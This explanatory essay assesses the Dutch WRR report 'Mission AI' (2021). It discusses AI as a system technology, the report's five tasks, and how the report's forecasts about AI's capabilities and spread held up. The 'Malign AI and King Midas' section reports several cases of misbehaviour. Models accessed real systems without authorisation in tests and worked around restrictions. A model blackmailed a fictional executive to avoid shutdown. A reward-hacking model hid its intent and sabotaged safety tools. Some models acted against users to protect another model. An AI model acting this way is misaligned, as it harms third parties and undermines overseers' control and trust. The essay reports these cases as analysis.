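# The Dutch WRR report "Mission AI" (2021): AI as a system technology, and how its expectations held up

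## What is the report, and why does it call AI a system technology?

*Opgave ai* (2021), by Prins, Sheikh and colleagues, is a report on artificial intelligence (AI) that the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR, its Dutch initials) presented to the Dutch government in November 2021. The WRR calls AI a "system technology", one of a small class of technologies that come to be used everywhere and change the societies that adopt them. The class also includes the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer. The WRR studied how earlier societies had dealt with such technologies, drew five tasks from that history, and organised its advice to the government around them.

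The WRR is an independent advisory body founded in 1972. The King appoints its members, who are professors, and it studies long-term questions that cut across ministries. It sets its own work programme, but the cabinet suggested this study.

### From request to report

On 11 June 2018 the state secretary for economic affairs, on behalf of the cabinet, asked the WRR for advice on AI and "public values", a Dutch policy term for goods such as privacy, safety and equal treatment. The date and sender come from *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Blok, 2021), the letter with which the economic affairs minister sent the finished report to parliament. Six members of the government signed the cabinet's October 2022 reply to the report, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Tweede Kamer, 2022).

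By 2018 there were many studies of AI's effects. The minister for legal protection told the senate that each kept to a single discipline, and some to a single sector, although the effects were legal, economic, ethical and technical at once (Eerste Kamer, *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming*, 2018). The cabinet also hoped for something it could bring to European and international discussions.

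The project opened on 2 October 2018 with a meeting of more than seventy officials, researchers and business people. The prime minister attended the first part. According to the WRR's *Verslag van de Hollands Spoor-bijeenkomst over Artificiële Intelligentie* (2018), the participants considered AI a catch-all term, and the science journalist Bennie Mols pointed out that the Netherlands, unlike a growing number of countries, still had no national AI strategy. Over the next three years, the project group read academic literature and policy papers, spoke with more than 170 outside experts and commissioned five background papers. Freedomlab, an Amsterdam think tank formerly headed by Haroon Sheikh, one of the project's two coordinators, wrote one of these papers, on AI as a general-purpose technology. Several of the report's historical examples are based on it. Six outside readers, including the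 AI researcher Luc Steels and the innovation scholar Koen Frenken, commented on the drafts.

The Dutch report has six authors and runs to 512 pages, according to the trade publication Computable. The English book, *Mission AI*, by Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers, followed in January 2023, just after the launch of the chatbot ChatGPT. Its three authors state in the preface that they did not update the text, so it describes AI as it stood in 2021, but that they did adapt it for foreign readers. In the introduction, for example, they replaced Philips, ING and Schiphol airport with Siemens, Airbus and Spotify as companies that use AI.

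### Three criteria, and a new name

People already often compared AI to electricity when the WRR took up the subject. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had done so, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had compared AI to fire. Sheikh and colleagues thought that few people had worked out the comparison with electricity in detail, and they try to do so in the fourth chapter of the English book.

They start from economists who have asked why growth comes in bursts. Joseph Schumpeter put it down to sets of new technologies whose effect wears off in time. Carlota Perez counted five such clusters since the Industrial Revolution, among them steam power and railways, and information and telecommunications. The concept that does most of the work in the chapter is narrower. In 1992 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described what they called a general-purpose technology, which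 has to meet three criteria:

- It is pervasive, meaning that many sectors, production processes and products use it.
- It has great scope for technical improvement, so that it keeps getting cheaper and more efficient.
- It sets off complementary innovations, inventions elsewhere that build on it and raise productivity across the economy.

As evidence that AI is pervasive, Sheikh and colleagues point to its use in manufacturing, farming, government, entertainment, finance and medicine. They judge AI to be "well on the way" to pervading society, which implies that it does not yet do so. As evidence of technical improvement, they cite Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles about every two years, along with a series of research milestones and the promise of new techniques. Moore's law is odd evidence here because it describes improvement in computer chips, and the computer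 is already a separate system technology. The research milestones are better evidence that AI itself is improving.

"Mission AI" concedes that AI is "simply too young" for conclusive proof of complementary innovation. It points to early signs of higher productivity and otherwise relies on forecasts of large gains by Accenture, PwC, McKinsey and Deloitte, firms that sell advice on adopting new technology. It still concludes that AI satisfies all three criteria, and repeats this without reservation in the chapter's summary. A stricter verdict for 2021 would have been that AI was meeting the first two criteria and that people expected it to meet the last.

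"Mission AI" gives three reasons for calling AI a "system technology" rather than using the economists' term, "general-purpose technology". First, economists who study general-purpose technologies mostly try to measure their effect on growth, which requires very complex models and leads to endless dispute. The WRR wanted to describe qualitative changes, such as how electric appliances changed the position of women. Second, economists disagree about whether there have been three industrial revolutions or four, and many draw timelines with exact start and end dates. The WRR was looking for general patterns and saw no need to commit to a count or to dates. Third, "general-purpose" emphasizes versatility, while the WRR wanted a word that conveyed two other features. Such a technology works only in combination with other components, as electricity does with generators, cables and batteries, and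 AI does with data and hardware. It also becomes part of a society's other systems through a long process of adaptation, trial and negotiation.

The term "system technology" shifts the emphasis, but the book defines it by the same three criteria as "general-purpose technology", so any technology that meets the older definition also meets the new one. By declining to measure effects or fix dates, the WRR removes most of the ways to show that the classification is wrong. An economist's claim that a technology raised growth in a given period is much easier to disprove than a claim about qualitative change over an open-ended period.

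"Mission AI" acknowledges criticism of the concept it borrows, the general-purpose technology. Scholars don't agree on a definition. Some recognise only a handful of these technologies, while one author finds twenty-eight in other people's work. The printing press and the steamship each had few uses but still changed society radically, which suggests that a technology can do this without having many uses. "Mission AI" refers readers to a 2008 critique by Field of the various ways scholars use the term. It also reports a 2019 objection from Alessandro Nuvolari, who argued that single technologies are the wrong unit to study because economies change through blocks of innovations that develop together, such as semiconductors, computers, software and network equipment.

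In their reply to Nuvolari, they largely agree. The "system" in their term includes the surrounding technologies, and they insist that no system technology works by itself. But if computers, chips and software form one block, AI might be the latest part of that block rather than a fifth system technology alongside the computer. The history of computing would then be the most instructive, and steam and electricity would matter less.

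### What people expected of the car

The cabinet had asked the WRR how AI would affect public values. More than three hundred sets of ethical principles for AI already existed, most of them lists of values such as transparency, privacy and non-discrimination. The WRR answered that no such list can be complete, because a technology used everywhere can affect any public value, and its best example is the car.

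In the early twentieth century, horses covered city streets with large amounts of dung that stank and spread disease, so many people welcomed the car as a cleaner form of transport. Cars did get rid of the manure, but people didn't foresee that they would also pollute and make cities harder to live in for other reasons. Some early motorists even drove for their health, believing that the "thin air" at speed was good for the lungs. People were judging the car as a better version of something familiar, a mistake for which Shoshana Zuboff, a critic of the technology industry, coined the phrase "horseless carriage syndrome".

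The car's wider effects took decades to appear. Cars gave Americans the motel and the drive-in cinema and helped form the youth culture of the 1960s. The historian Sarah Seo has shown that the car, though a symbol of freedom, also greatly increased the power of the police over citizens' private lives, which hardly anyone in 1900 would have predicted.

Sheikh and colleagues draw a second lesson from the car, which is that regulation and commercial success need not conflict. Driving tests, insurance, seat belts and roadworthiness checks made driving safer, and in their view this made people more willing to drive. The argument is plausible for cars but weaker as a general law, since nobody can compare the regulated car with an unregulated one over the same century. Sheikh and colleagues also acknowledge that outright prohibitions can hold a technology back.

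### Where AI differs from its predecessors

"Mission AI" says that AI differs from earlier system technologies, partly in the nature of the technology and its origins. An engine is a tangible object, whereas AI, like electricity, exists only as part of a product or service. Researchers worked on both AI and electricity out of curiosity, long before they saw a lucrative use, while the developers of the combustion engine knew from the outset what they wanted it for. The American military research agency DARPA was an important early funder of AI, but it paid for fundamental research, and military uses are a small part of the whole. In this respect, AI is closer to biotechnology than to space technology. But AI developers are more scattered than biotechnologists, who mostly work in large laboratories, and this affects AI developers' ability to set universal standards.

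The other differences are in the society that receives the technology. The British government largely left the steam engine to the market, and the car matured under governments that believed in steering the economy. AI emerged when resistance to such steering was strong. Citizens, journalists and scholars have far more influence than factory workers had during the Industrial Revolution. People are also less willing to bear the losses from change and expect a larger share of the gains, which Trajtenberg calls the "democratization of expectations". Questions about AI have been international from the start because of global markets, trade agreements, human rights and technical standards. Scientists now have organisations and codes of conduct that those in the age of steam lacked.

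Sheikh and colleagues add to these contrasts some features of what Perez calls a techno-economic paradigm, the way of thinking and working that a major technology brings with it. Digital products are never finished, because updates keep changing them. Much of the technology is hidden in layers of hardware, software and networks. It can also act on other technology without human involvement, as when a camera photographs a speeding car and a system automatically sends the registered keeper a penalty notice.

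These comparisons leave out the possibility that AI might take over part of the work of invention, including inventing better AI. The history of steam gives no reason to consider this possibility, because steam engines never designed other steam engines.

### The five tasks

From the earlier cases the authors derive five tasks that, in their view, any society faces when it takes up a system technology:

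- Demystification means replacing inflated hopes and fears with a realistic picture of what the technology can do.
- Contextualization means getting it to work outside the laboratory, by arranging the supporting technologies, skills and working methods that it needs.
- Engagement means involving the people whom the technology affects, so that its first users, typically large companies and governments, do not shape it alone.
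- Regulation means setting rules, both for the technology and for longer-term developments around it such as mass surveillance and monopoly power.
- Positioning means working out how a country should relate to others, in its earning capacity and in its security.

The authors stress that these overlap and do not come in a fixed order. The WRR later attached two recommendations to each.

"Mission AI" supports its argument with many historical cases. On demystification, Henry Ford believed in the 1920s that aeroplanes, radio and film would lead to a "United States of the World", while Thomas Edison experimented on a dog to make the public afraid of his rival's alternating current. On contextualization, the first American tractors were no better than horses and initially caught on where the prairie was too large for the available animals. On engagement, the report discusses the Luddites, English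 workers who smashed their employers' machines in the 1810s. Sheikh and colleagues read them as defenders of workers' rights who helped lay the foundations of the trade unions, rather than as enemies of technology as such. On regulation, the report cites nineteenth-century producers who whitened milk with chalk until food laws stopped them.

### Does the history support the tasks?

Sheikh and colleagues deny twice that they expect history to repeat itself, and they warn against "linear extrapolations from the past" because these leave out the unexpected effects that matter most. Yet they seem to make such extrapolations themselves. They call the five tasks universal, and when they turn from the regulation of cars, trains and food to that of AI, they write that "a similar pattern is likely to emerge".

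The two positions are compatible if we distinguish the tasks from the effects. A sensible official in 1900 could have predicted that cars would need roads and traffic rules, and that pedestrians would want a say, even though nobody could have predicted the motel. The WRR's tasks are similarly modest predictions about what work will come up, and they leave open how it will turn out. But the tasks are very broad. Almost any important technology needs public understanding, workable conditions and rules, so it is hard to think of a future for AI that would count as evidence against the scheme.

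In the cover letter to the prime minister, Prins and colleagues derive the five tasks from the special character of AI as a system technology. The English book makes the same point by claiming that system technologies attract myths, unlike lawnmowers and toasters. But many of the chapter's examples concern margarine, the barcode, the gramophone and genetically modified crops, none of which the WRR names as a system technology. Critics attacked margarine as artificial and unnatural, much as others attacked electric street lighting for defying the biblical separation of light and darkness. If margarine also needed demystifying, then the need does not come from being a system technology. The advice could therefore be sound even if the classification were wrong, but the classification also supports the advice less than the WRR suggests.

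The selection of cases is another weak point. Mission AI openly states that it "draw[s] pragmatically on historical sources" to find relevant parallels, but a search for parallels will tend to find them. The four technologies at the centre of the comparison also all succeeded. A fairer test would give equal weight to technologies that promised a great deal and then stalled or were rejected. The report does discuss nuclear power after Chernobyl and Fukushima, and Europe's refusal of genetically modified crops, but mainly to show how much public perception matters.

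To demystify AI, a government also has to tell realistic fears from unrealistic ones, which requires a view of what AI itself will be able to do. It cannot get that view from the history of engines, and the horse manure episode shows how easily people misjudge a technology in its early years. The WRR still took such a view, and classed the fear that a malevolent AI might take over the world as unrealistic.

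## What did the report expect AI to be able to do, and what happened?

The WRR attached no dates or probabilities to its expectations about AI, and Sheikh and colleagues write in their introduction that "no one knows" how the technology will develop. The expectations therefore can't be scored as right or wrong, but we can still judge their direction and how much the WRR relied on them. Much of the discussion of AI's limits reports scientists' opinions, many of them from a 2018 book of interviews, and the WRR endorsed only some of these.

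### Reports and journalism

The introduction to "Mission AI" opens with lines from an essay that The Guardian published in September 2020, in which a "thinking robot" tells readers not to be afraid. The text came from GPT-3, a large language model built by the American company OpenAI. A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to continue a passage. Prins and colleagues wrote that humans had written their whole report, and that they expected advice of this kind to remain human work. They expected the same of journalism in the Dutch edition, but only of "the larger part" of it in the English edition.

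The reason *Mission AI* gave was that people had played a large part in the Guardian essay. But according to its fifth chapter, GPT-3 generated eight essays, and editors assembled the final version from passages they selected. The sentences were the model's, so the English introduction is wrong to state that humans "had indeed written much of the article". The help a model needed in 2020 is also poor evidence of how much a later one would need.

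By 2025 the Dutch wording was already too strong. Russell, Karpinska, Akinode and colleagues ran detection software on 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025 and classed about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated (*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, 2025). Liang, Zhang, Codreanu and colleagues estimated that language models had written or altered nearly 14% of the text in United Nations press releases by late 2024 (*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, 2025). Detection software makes mistakes, and both figures are old for a fast-moving field, but they fit the English wording better than the Dutch.

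Research papers are closer to what the WRR produces. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) reports that by late November 2026 about half of new mathematics papers disclosed a contribution from AI. That contribution may be a proof or a calculation rather than prose, so people may still write most of the text.

### GPT-3 as a stunt, and then ChatGPT

When the WRR published its report, language models were already the most general AI systems. But the book's survey of language processing describes systems "limited to specific tasks", such as correcting spelling, translating, filtering spam and answering customers' questions. In its chapter on myths, the book cites GPT-3 as an example of how demonstrations mislead the public. Sheikh and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3 could produce credible text from little input, but they do not ask what else such a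 program might be able to do. Users could already get it to translate, summarise and answer questions without training it separately for each task.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a successor to GPT-3, on 30 November 2022. Mols (2025), who had written one of the WRR's background papers, called the effect of such systems on how people handle information a revolution. In *Generatieve AI* (2023), the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute for technology and society, called ChatGPT and its competitors a step towards computers that can perform a great many tasks. It found that experts disagreed about how far this would go. The governance journal Goed Bestuur en Toezicht (2025) contrasted the systems that arrived in late 2022 with the previous decade's applications, each made for one domain, such as detecting skin cancer or money laundering.

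In a January 2023 animation, released two months after ChatGPT, the WRR (2023) again compared AI with steam and electricity, called it "unpredictable" and expected a major transition over "the coming decades". Calling AI unpredictable has proved more accurate than the book's account of what language systems could do.

### Would AI soon equal humans?

Sheikh and colleagues called the belief that AI will soon equal humans a myth. They were referring to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks, which the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected in 2029. They thought AGI was "far beyond the reach of current methods" and that getting closer would take further fundamental breakthroughs. They thought researchers were much more likely, for the time being, to produce more "narrow" systems, each better than people at one specific task.

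*Mission AI* starts its case with machines whose victories people had read too much into. IBM's Watson beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but nearly 95% of the show's answers are titles of Wikipedia pages, so the win showed skill at searching rather than a command of language. A cancer centre in Texas tried Watson but ended the partnership in 2017 because some of the recommendations were "unsafe and incorrect". AlphaGo, which defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had hardly any uses outside such games.

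Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two critics of current methods, explain this pattern with what they call the "AI gap" between expectation and reality. It has three causes:

- People credit a machine with intelligence because a human would need intelligence for the same task.
- They mistake progress on an easy problem for progress on a hard one, as when they took success at *Jeopardy!* for an understanding of language.
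- They assume that a system that copes with easy conditions, such as a motorway, will soon cope with a city centre.

The argument depends most on a claim by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who thinks it is a mistake to treat narrow and general intelligence as two points on the same line. If she is right, a long run of narrow successes need not bring anyone closer to AGI. The book compares this to trying to reach the moon by climbing taller and taller trees.

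All this described Watson and AlphaGo fairly, but it is a poor guide to what came next. The leading systems of 2026 are general models, and people use the same model for law, programming and mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). That autumn, people used general-purpose models to crack dozens of historical ciphers, according to AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (October 2026). An engineer working with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took six hours to crack one of them, an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals.

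AI now appears more capable even in medicine, where Watson failed. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI tested a diagnostic system on very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. The cases were simulated, so the result does not establish how the system would do with patients.

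AI still does not match people at everything. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The WRR's literal statement that AI would not soon equal humans has therefore held up so far, five years on, but the WRR was wrong to expect that progress would mostly mean more narrow systems.

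Developers got from GPT-3 to the models of 2026 largely by training larger models on more data and by adding reasoning training, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers after working through intermediate steps. On a generous reading, these methods are the breakthroughs that the WRR called for. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, had already trained a language model to prove theorems, but it took years of further research to produce one that could disprove Erdős's conjecture.

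On a stricter reading, the main ingredients already existed. The book's second chapter explains both neural networks and reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, and GPT-3 had come out a year earlier. Developers then reached the new abilities by extending existing methods that supposedly led nowhere. This reading seems closer to the truth. The WRR never defined a breakthrough, so almost any later success could count as one, but it did indicate where it expected new ideas to come from, and its examples did not include larger language models.

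### What machine learning lacked

Those examples follow from the book's criticisms of machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data rather than following rules that people have written. Sheikh and colleagues call it superficial, inefficient, opaque and lacking in common sense. Several of these criticisms come from pioneers of machine learning. Yoshua Bengio argued that neural networks pick up surface regularities but not abstract concepts, and Geoffrey Hinton argued that a child learns to recognise apples from a few examples while an algorithm needs thousands.

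"Mission AI" illustrated AI's lack of common sense with a question from Marcus: if you stick a pin into a carrot, which of the two ends up with a hole in it? People answer from a large stock of knowledge that they never spell out. The report argued that a learning program has no access to this knowledge. Today's chatbots easily answer the question and variations on it. In learning to predict text on almost every subject, a model also learns a good deal about what happens when people stick sharp things into soft ones. People had left more traces of this knowledge in their writing than the WRR thought. Correct answers to the carrot question don't establish whether a model grasps a concept in Bengio's sense.

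The other illustration is the CAPTCHA, a test that asks website visitors to prove they are human, for instance by selecting every photo that contains a tree. Someone who sees only part of a tree can recognise it from the bushes around it, and the WRR thought this required common sense. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) solved all the picture tests they tried with an ordinary image-recognition model, a narrow system that nobody would credit with common sense. Passing the test therefore does not show common sense. The WRR had assumed that a machine must need common sense for a task because people do, which is the first mistake it warns against in the report's later chapter on myths.

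Hinton's complaint about inefficiency has partly held up. Training a language model still takes far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but a trained model can often pick up a new task from a handful of examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, had already reported this, so the WRR's contrast with the child was incomplete even in 2021.

The complaint about opacity has held up best. According to the book, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind expected most systems to stop being black boxes within a decade, while Judea Pearl thought that methods based on correlation could not provide real explanations. Hassabis's decade ends around 2028, and his prediction looks doubtful. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

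As a remedy, many of the experts in the book favoured hybrids of machine learning and the older "symbolic" AI, in which people write the rules. DARPA, for example, was funding models with built-in categories such as objects, places and actors. The WRR was sympathetic to this view but did not commit to it, and expected the best approach to vary by application. Language models instead acquired much of their common sense from text. Symbolic software has since returned as a way to check their work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries, with a conventional rule-based program checking every step. This partly vindicates the advocates of hybrids, although the book describes a different combination.

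The WRR judged the importance of fundamental research better than one prominent expert. The computer scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee had argued in 2018 that breakthroughs as important as earlier ones were unlikely in the near future, so applications now deserved more attention than fundamental research. Sheikh and colleagues reject this in a footnote and argue at length that laboratory research would remain as important as before. This was the right advice for a government deciding whether to keep funding research, although they based it on the many flaws in existing methods and not on foreseeing ChatGPT. It fits poorly with their statement elsewhere that AGI was "only a very distant prospect", because someone who thinks major breakthroughs may come soon has reason to be unsure when AGI will arrive, rather than confident that it is far off.

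### Malign AI and King Midas

The WRR considers malign AI a myth. It traces the fear back through Frankenstein to Prometheus, and argues that such stories give machines human traits they can't reasonably be expected to develop, such as a lust for power or a fear of death. It quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who sees intelligence as the ability to attain goals and says it doesn't supply the goals themselves. The WRR adds that malign AI would require AGI, and that worrying about it distracts from threats that already exist.

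"Mission AI" takes seriously the risk of a machine that is too good at pursuing a badly chosen goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that this included his food and his family. Russell's modern example is an algorithm that selects social media posts to get as many clicks as possible. It can show people what they like, but it can also get more clicks by making their tastes more predictable. People with extreme views are easier to predict, so the algorithm nudges users towards extremes without anyone intending it. The example illustrates the risk whether or not social media really worked this way.

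Events have supported the warning about Midas. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic says the models pursued only the exercise they had been given, sometimes tried to stop the task, and never tried to hide what they did.

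The software's wrong information only partly explains the attack. When Anthropic's researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged that real harm had become more likely.

Another Anthropic report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), covers unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one incident a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. As in the legend, the trouble came from pursuing one aim at the expense of others. The incidents also don't look like attempts to escape human control.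 Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which reviews other recent tests, mentions models that used badly configured test environments, but no case of a model breaking out of a working one to reach systems that were off limits.

The claim that malign AI is a myth has held up less well. The Jerusalem Post reports that in simulated office settings in 2025, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in as many as 96% of the tested scenarios. It was most likely to do so when it faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. In one run, it threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair after processing emails suggesting the company would shut it down. Models from other developers behaved similarly. A program can do the harm that a fear of death would motivate without feeling that fear.

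Anthropic attributes Claude's blackmail threats to online text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and says newer models no longer behave this way, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The WRR had worried that frightening stories would turn the public against AI, but it did not consider that developers would train AI on them.

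A badly chosen goal can also make an AI appear malicious. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of "reward hacking", in which a model games the tests that determine its reward instead of doing the task. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the experimental model then hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, though no one had trained or told it to do so. In other case studies, Anthropic describes models that acted against a user's instructions to protect another model or influence an evaluation.

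No AI system has tried to take over the world, and much of the worst behaviour occurred in artificial tests. But the WRR distinguished too sharply between malign AI and AI with bad goals, and a thought experiment in its own report should have made it doubt that distinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine whose sole aim is to make paper clips, and which might begin by wiping out humanity so that nobody can interfere. The machine has no lust for power or ill will, but it would still act like the villains in films, because removing opposition helps with almost any goal. Dangerous behaviour has also appeared in systems short of AGI, although the WRR had assumed it would require AGI.

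### How other forecasters did

Like the WRR, many others expected too little of AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. The general public and "superforecasters", people who have predicted other subjects very well, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Todd was more optimistic than most, and had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

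These forecasters had already seen ChatGPT and the WRR had not, so the WRR's caution in 2021 is easier to excuse. But Todd also found that company leaders, whose promises the WRR most wanted the government to treat with suspicion, had been only slightly too optimistic. The WRR had good grounds for suspicion at the time, since experts had been announcing self-driving cars "within a few years" since 2012. The same suspicion would have led the government to misjudge forecasts about language models, though.

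Expectations have since moved towards Kurzweil's date of 2029 for AGI, which the WRR used to illustrate the myth. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate that Patel hosted the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation. Kurzweil may still be wrong, but 2029 is now within the range of dates that informed people debate.

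## Has AI spread through society as slowly as the report expected?

Forecasts like Patel's and Erdil's are mainly about what AI will be able to do, while Sheikh and colleagues predicted how long a society takes to absorb such a technology. They accept that technologies now spread around the world faster than they once did. But people still have to get a technology to work in practice and learn to trust it, which depends on social processes "that are not necessarily faster-moving now than they used to be". These processes move unevenly and often take decades.

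Because "Mission AI" expected AI to spread slowly, it could take a middle position between optimists, who thought self-driving cars and automated diagnosis would soon enrich society, and sceptics, who thought AI was overhyped. It said the optimists were right that AI had many uses and the sceptics were right that it would cause problems in the near future. It also said that nobody could foresee AI's effects. Thomas Edison, for example, meant his gramophone to be an office dictation machine.

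The report's prediction that AI will take decades to spread through society has no starting date. The count could begin with the first AI research in the 1950s, the advances in neural networks around 2012, or the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and an earlier date makes the prediction more likely to come true. Four years after ChatGPT, it is too early to confirm the prediction, but a fast enough transformation could already have refuted it.

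### How factories took up electricity

The book notes that electricity took years to bring a net gain in productivity, partly because owners had to reorganise their factories. The economic historian Paul David gave the classic account of this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were wondering why computers had raised productivity so little.

Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to the History News Network's retelling of David's paper. Electricity provided only 5% of industrial power in 1900, but 53% in 1920 and 78% in 1930, according to Inc42's *AI And Electricity*.

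The delay arose because factories had been built for steam power. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. Owners therefore built factories several floors high around the engine and placed machines where the shafts could reach them rather than in the order of the work.

Many owners began by replacing the steam engine with a large electric motor and keeping the shafts and belts. This brought almost no measurable gain, as Antoine Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* explains, and steam could still compete on cost. Owners then moved to the "group drive", in which one motor ran a cluster of machines, and eventually to the "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. Without the shafts, they could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines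 in the order that materials passed through them, and this rearrangement produced the large gains. Rinehart (2026), citing David in testimony to the US Senate, dated the change to after 1914–17.

It rarely paid owners to tear down a factory that still worked, so the new layout spread largely as companies built new plants. Steam had been slow too. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that its gains came only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. At first, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity much.

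These cases support the WRR, but they also show that the delay had specific causes, and AI may not share all of them. A company that adopts AI may have to change who does which job, who checks the results and who is liable for mistakes, but it doesn't have to demolish a building. Some of these changes are quicker than construction, but others require new laws or agreement from people who stand to lose.

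### How many people use AI, and how much?

Individuals have taken up AI much faster than the history of electricity would suggest. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023, a year after its release, and 800 million in October 2025. People could open ChatGPT on phones and computers they already owned, whereas households had to wait for cables before they could use electric light. This fits what the WRR conceded, that technologies now spread faster. Much of AI's speed therefore depended on computers and the internet, which had taken decades to spread.

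Counts of AI users include even people who ask one question a week. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses an American survey from August 2024 in which 40% of adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Because most of them used it infrequently, it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since, so the percentages are out of date, but the distinction between having tried AI and relying on it still matters.

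The AI researcher Nathan Lambert still considered AI "a rounding error in everyday life" in September 2026. *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a few weeks he spent away from work in New England, when it would have been easy not to think about AI at all. People there mostly knew it as a better search engine or a way to make fun images. This is one person's impression, but he works in AI and expects it to bring about a revolution, though he says it "could take a century".

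### How many firms use it?

AI adoption by European firms has closely followed the "fits and starts" pattern. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, about 8% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2021, the year of the WRR's report. The share was still about 8% in 2023, then rose to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. About 23% of Dutch firms used AI in 2024, according to Statistics Netherlands, which put them ahead of the EU average.

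The percentages that make AI's spread look faster than electrification measure different things. The historical figures give electricity's share of the power used by industry, while Eurostat counts any firm that uses at least one AI technology. By Eurostat's standard, a steam-powered factory with one electric motor would have counted as electrified.

Four economists at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that adoption in the United States was growing rapidly among both firms and consumers, but that most firms used AI very little or not at all. They did most of their analysis in June 2026. They also found clear signs of complementary innovation, such as coding assistants and new search tools, for which the WRR had mostly had to rely on forecasts.

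### Has productivity risen?

Heavy spending on AI does not necessarily mean that productivity, the amount workers produce per hour, has risen. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman, a former adviser to President Obama, puts American investment in data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, he estimates that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. The effect is small because companies import most of the equipment. Including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%.

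These estimates cover only the extra demand from spending by companies and shareholders, not any gains from people using AI at work. Furman believes such gains have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

In July 2026 Furman gave a rough estimate of those gains, which 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, reports for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. He thought AI might have added about half a percentage point to American productivity in total since 2019. Furman divided firms into three groups:

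- Some have become less productive for now, because they employ people to work out how to use AI but don't yet produce more.
- Most have not yet used AI on any real scale.
- Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and have gained markedly.

This matches the early years of factory electrification, when many firms paid for the new technology before they knew how to organise work around it. Economists call this pattern a J-curve because productivity dips before it rises. Furman expects annual productivity growth to increase from about 1.5% to 2.5%, well below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

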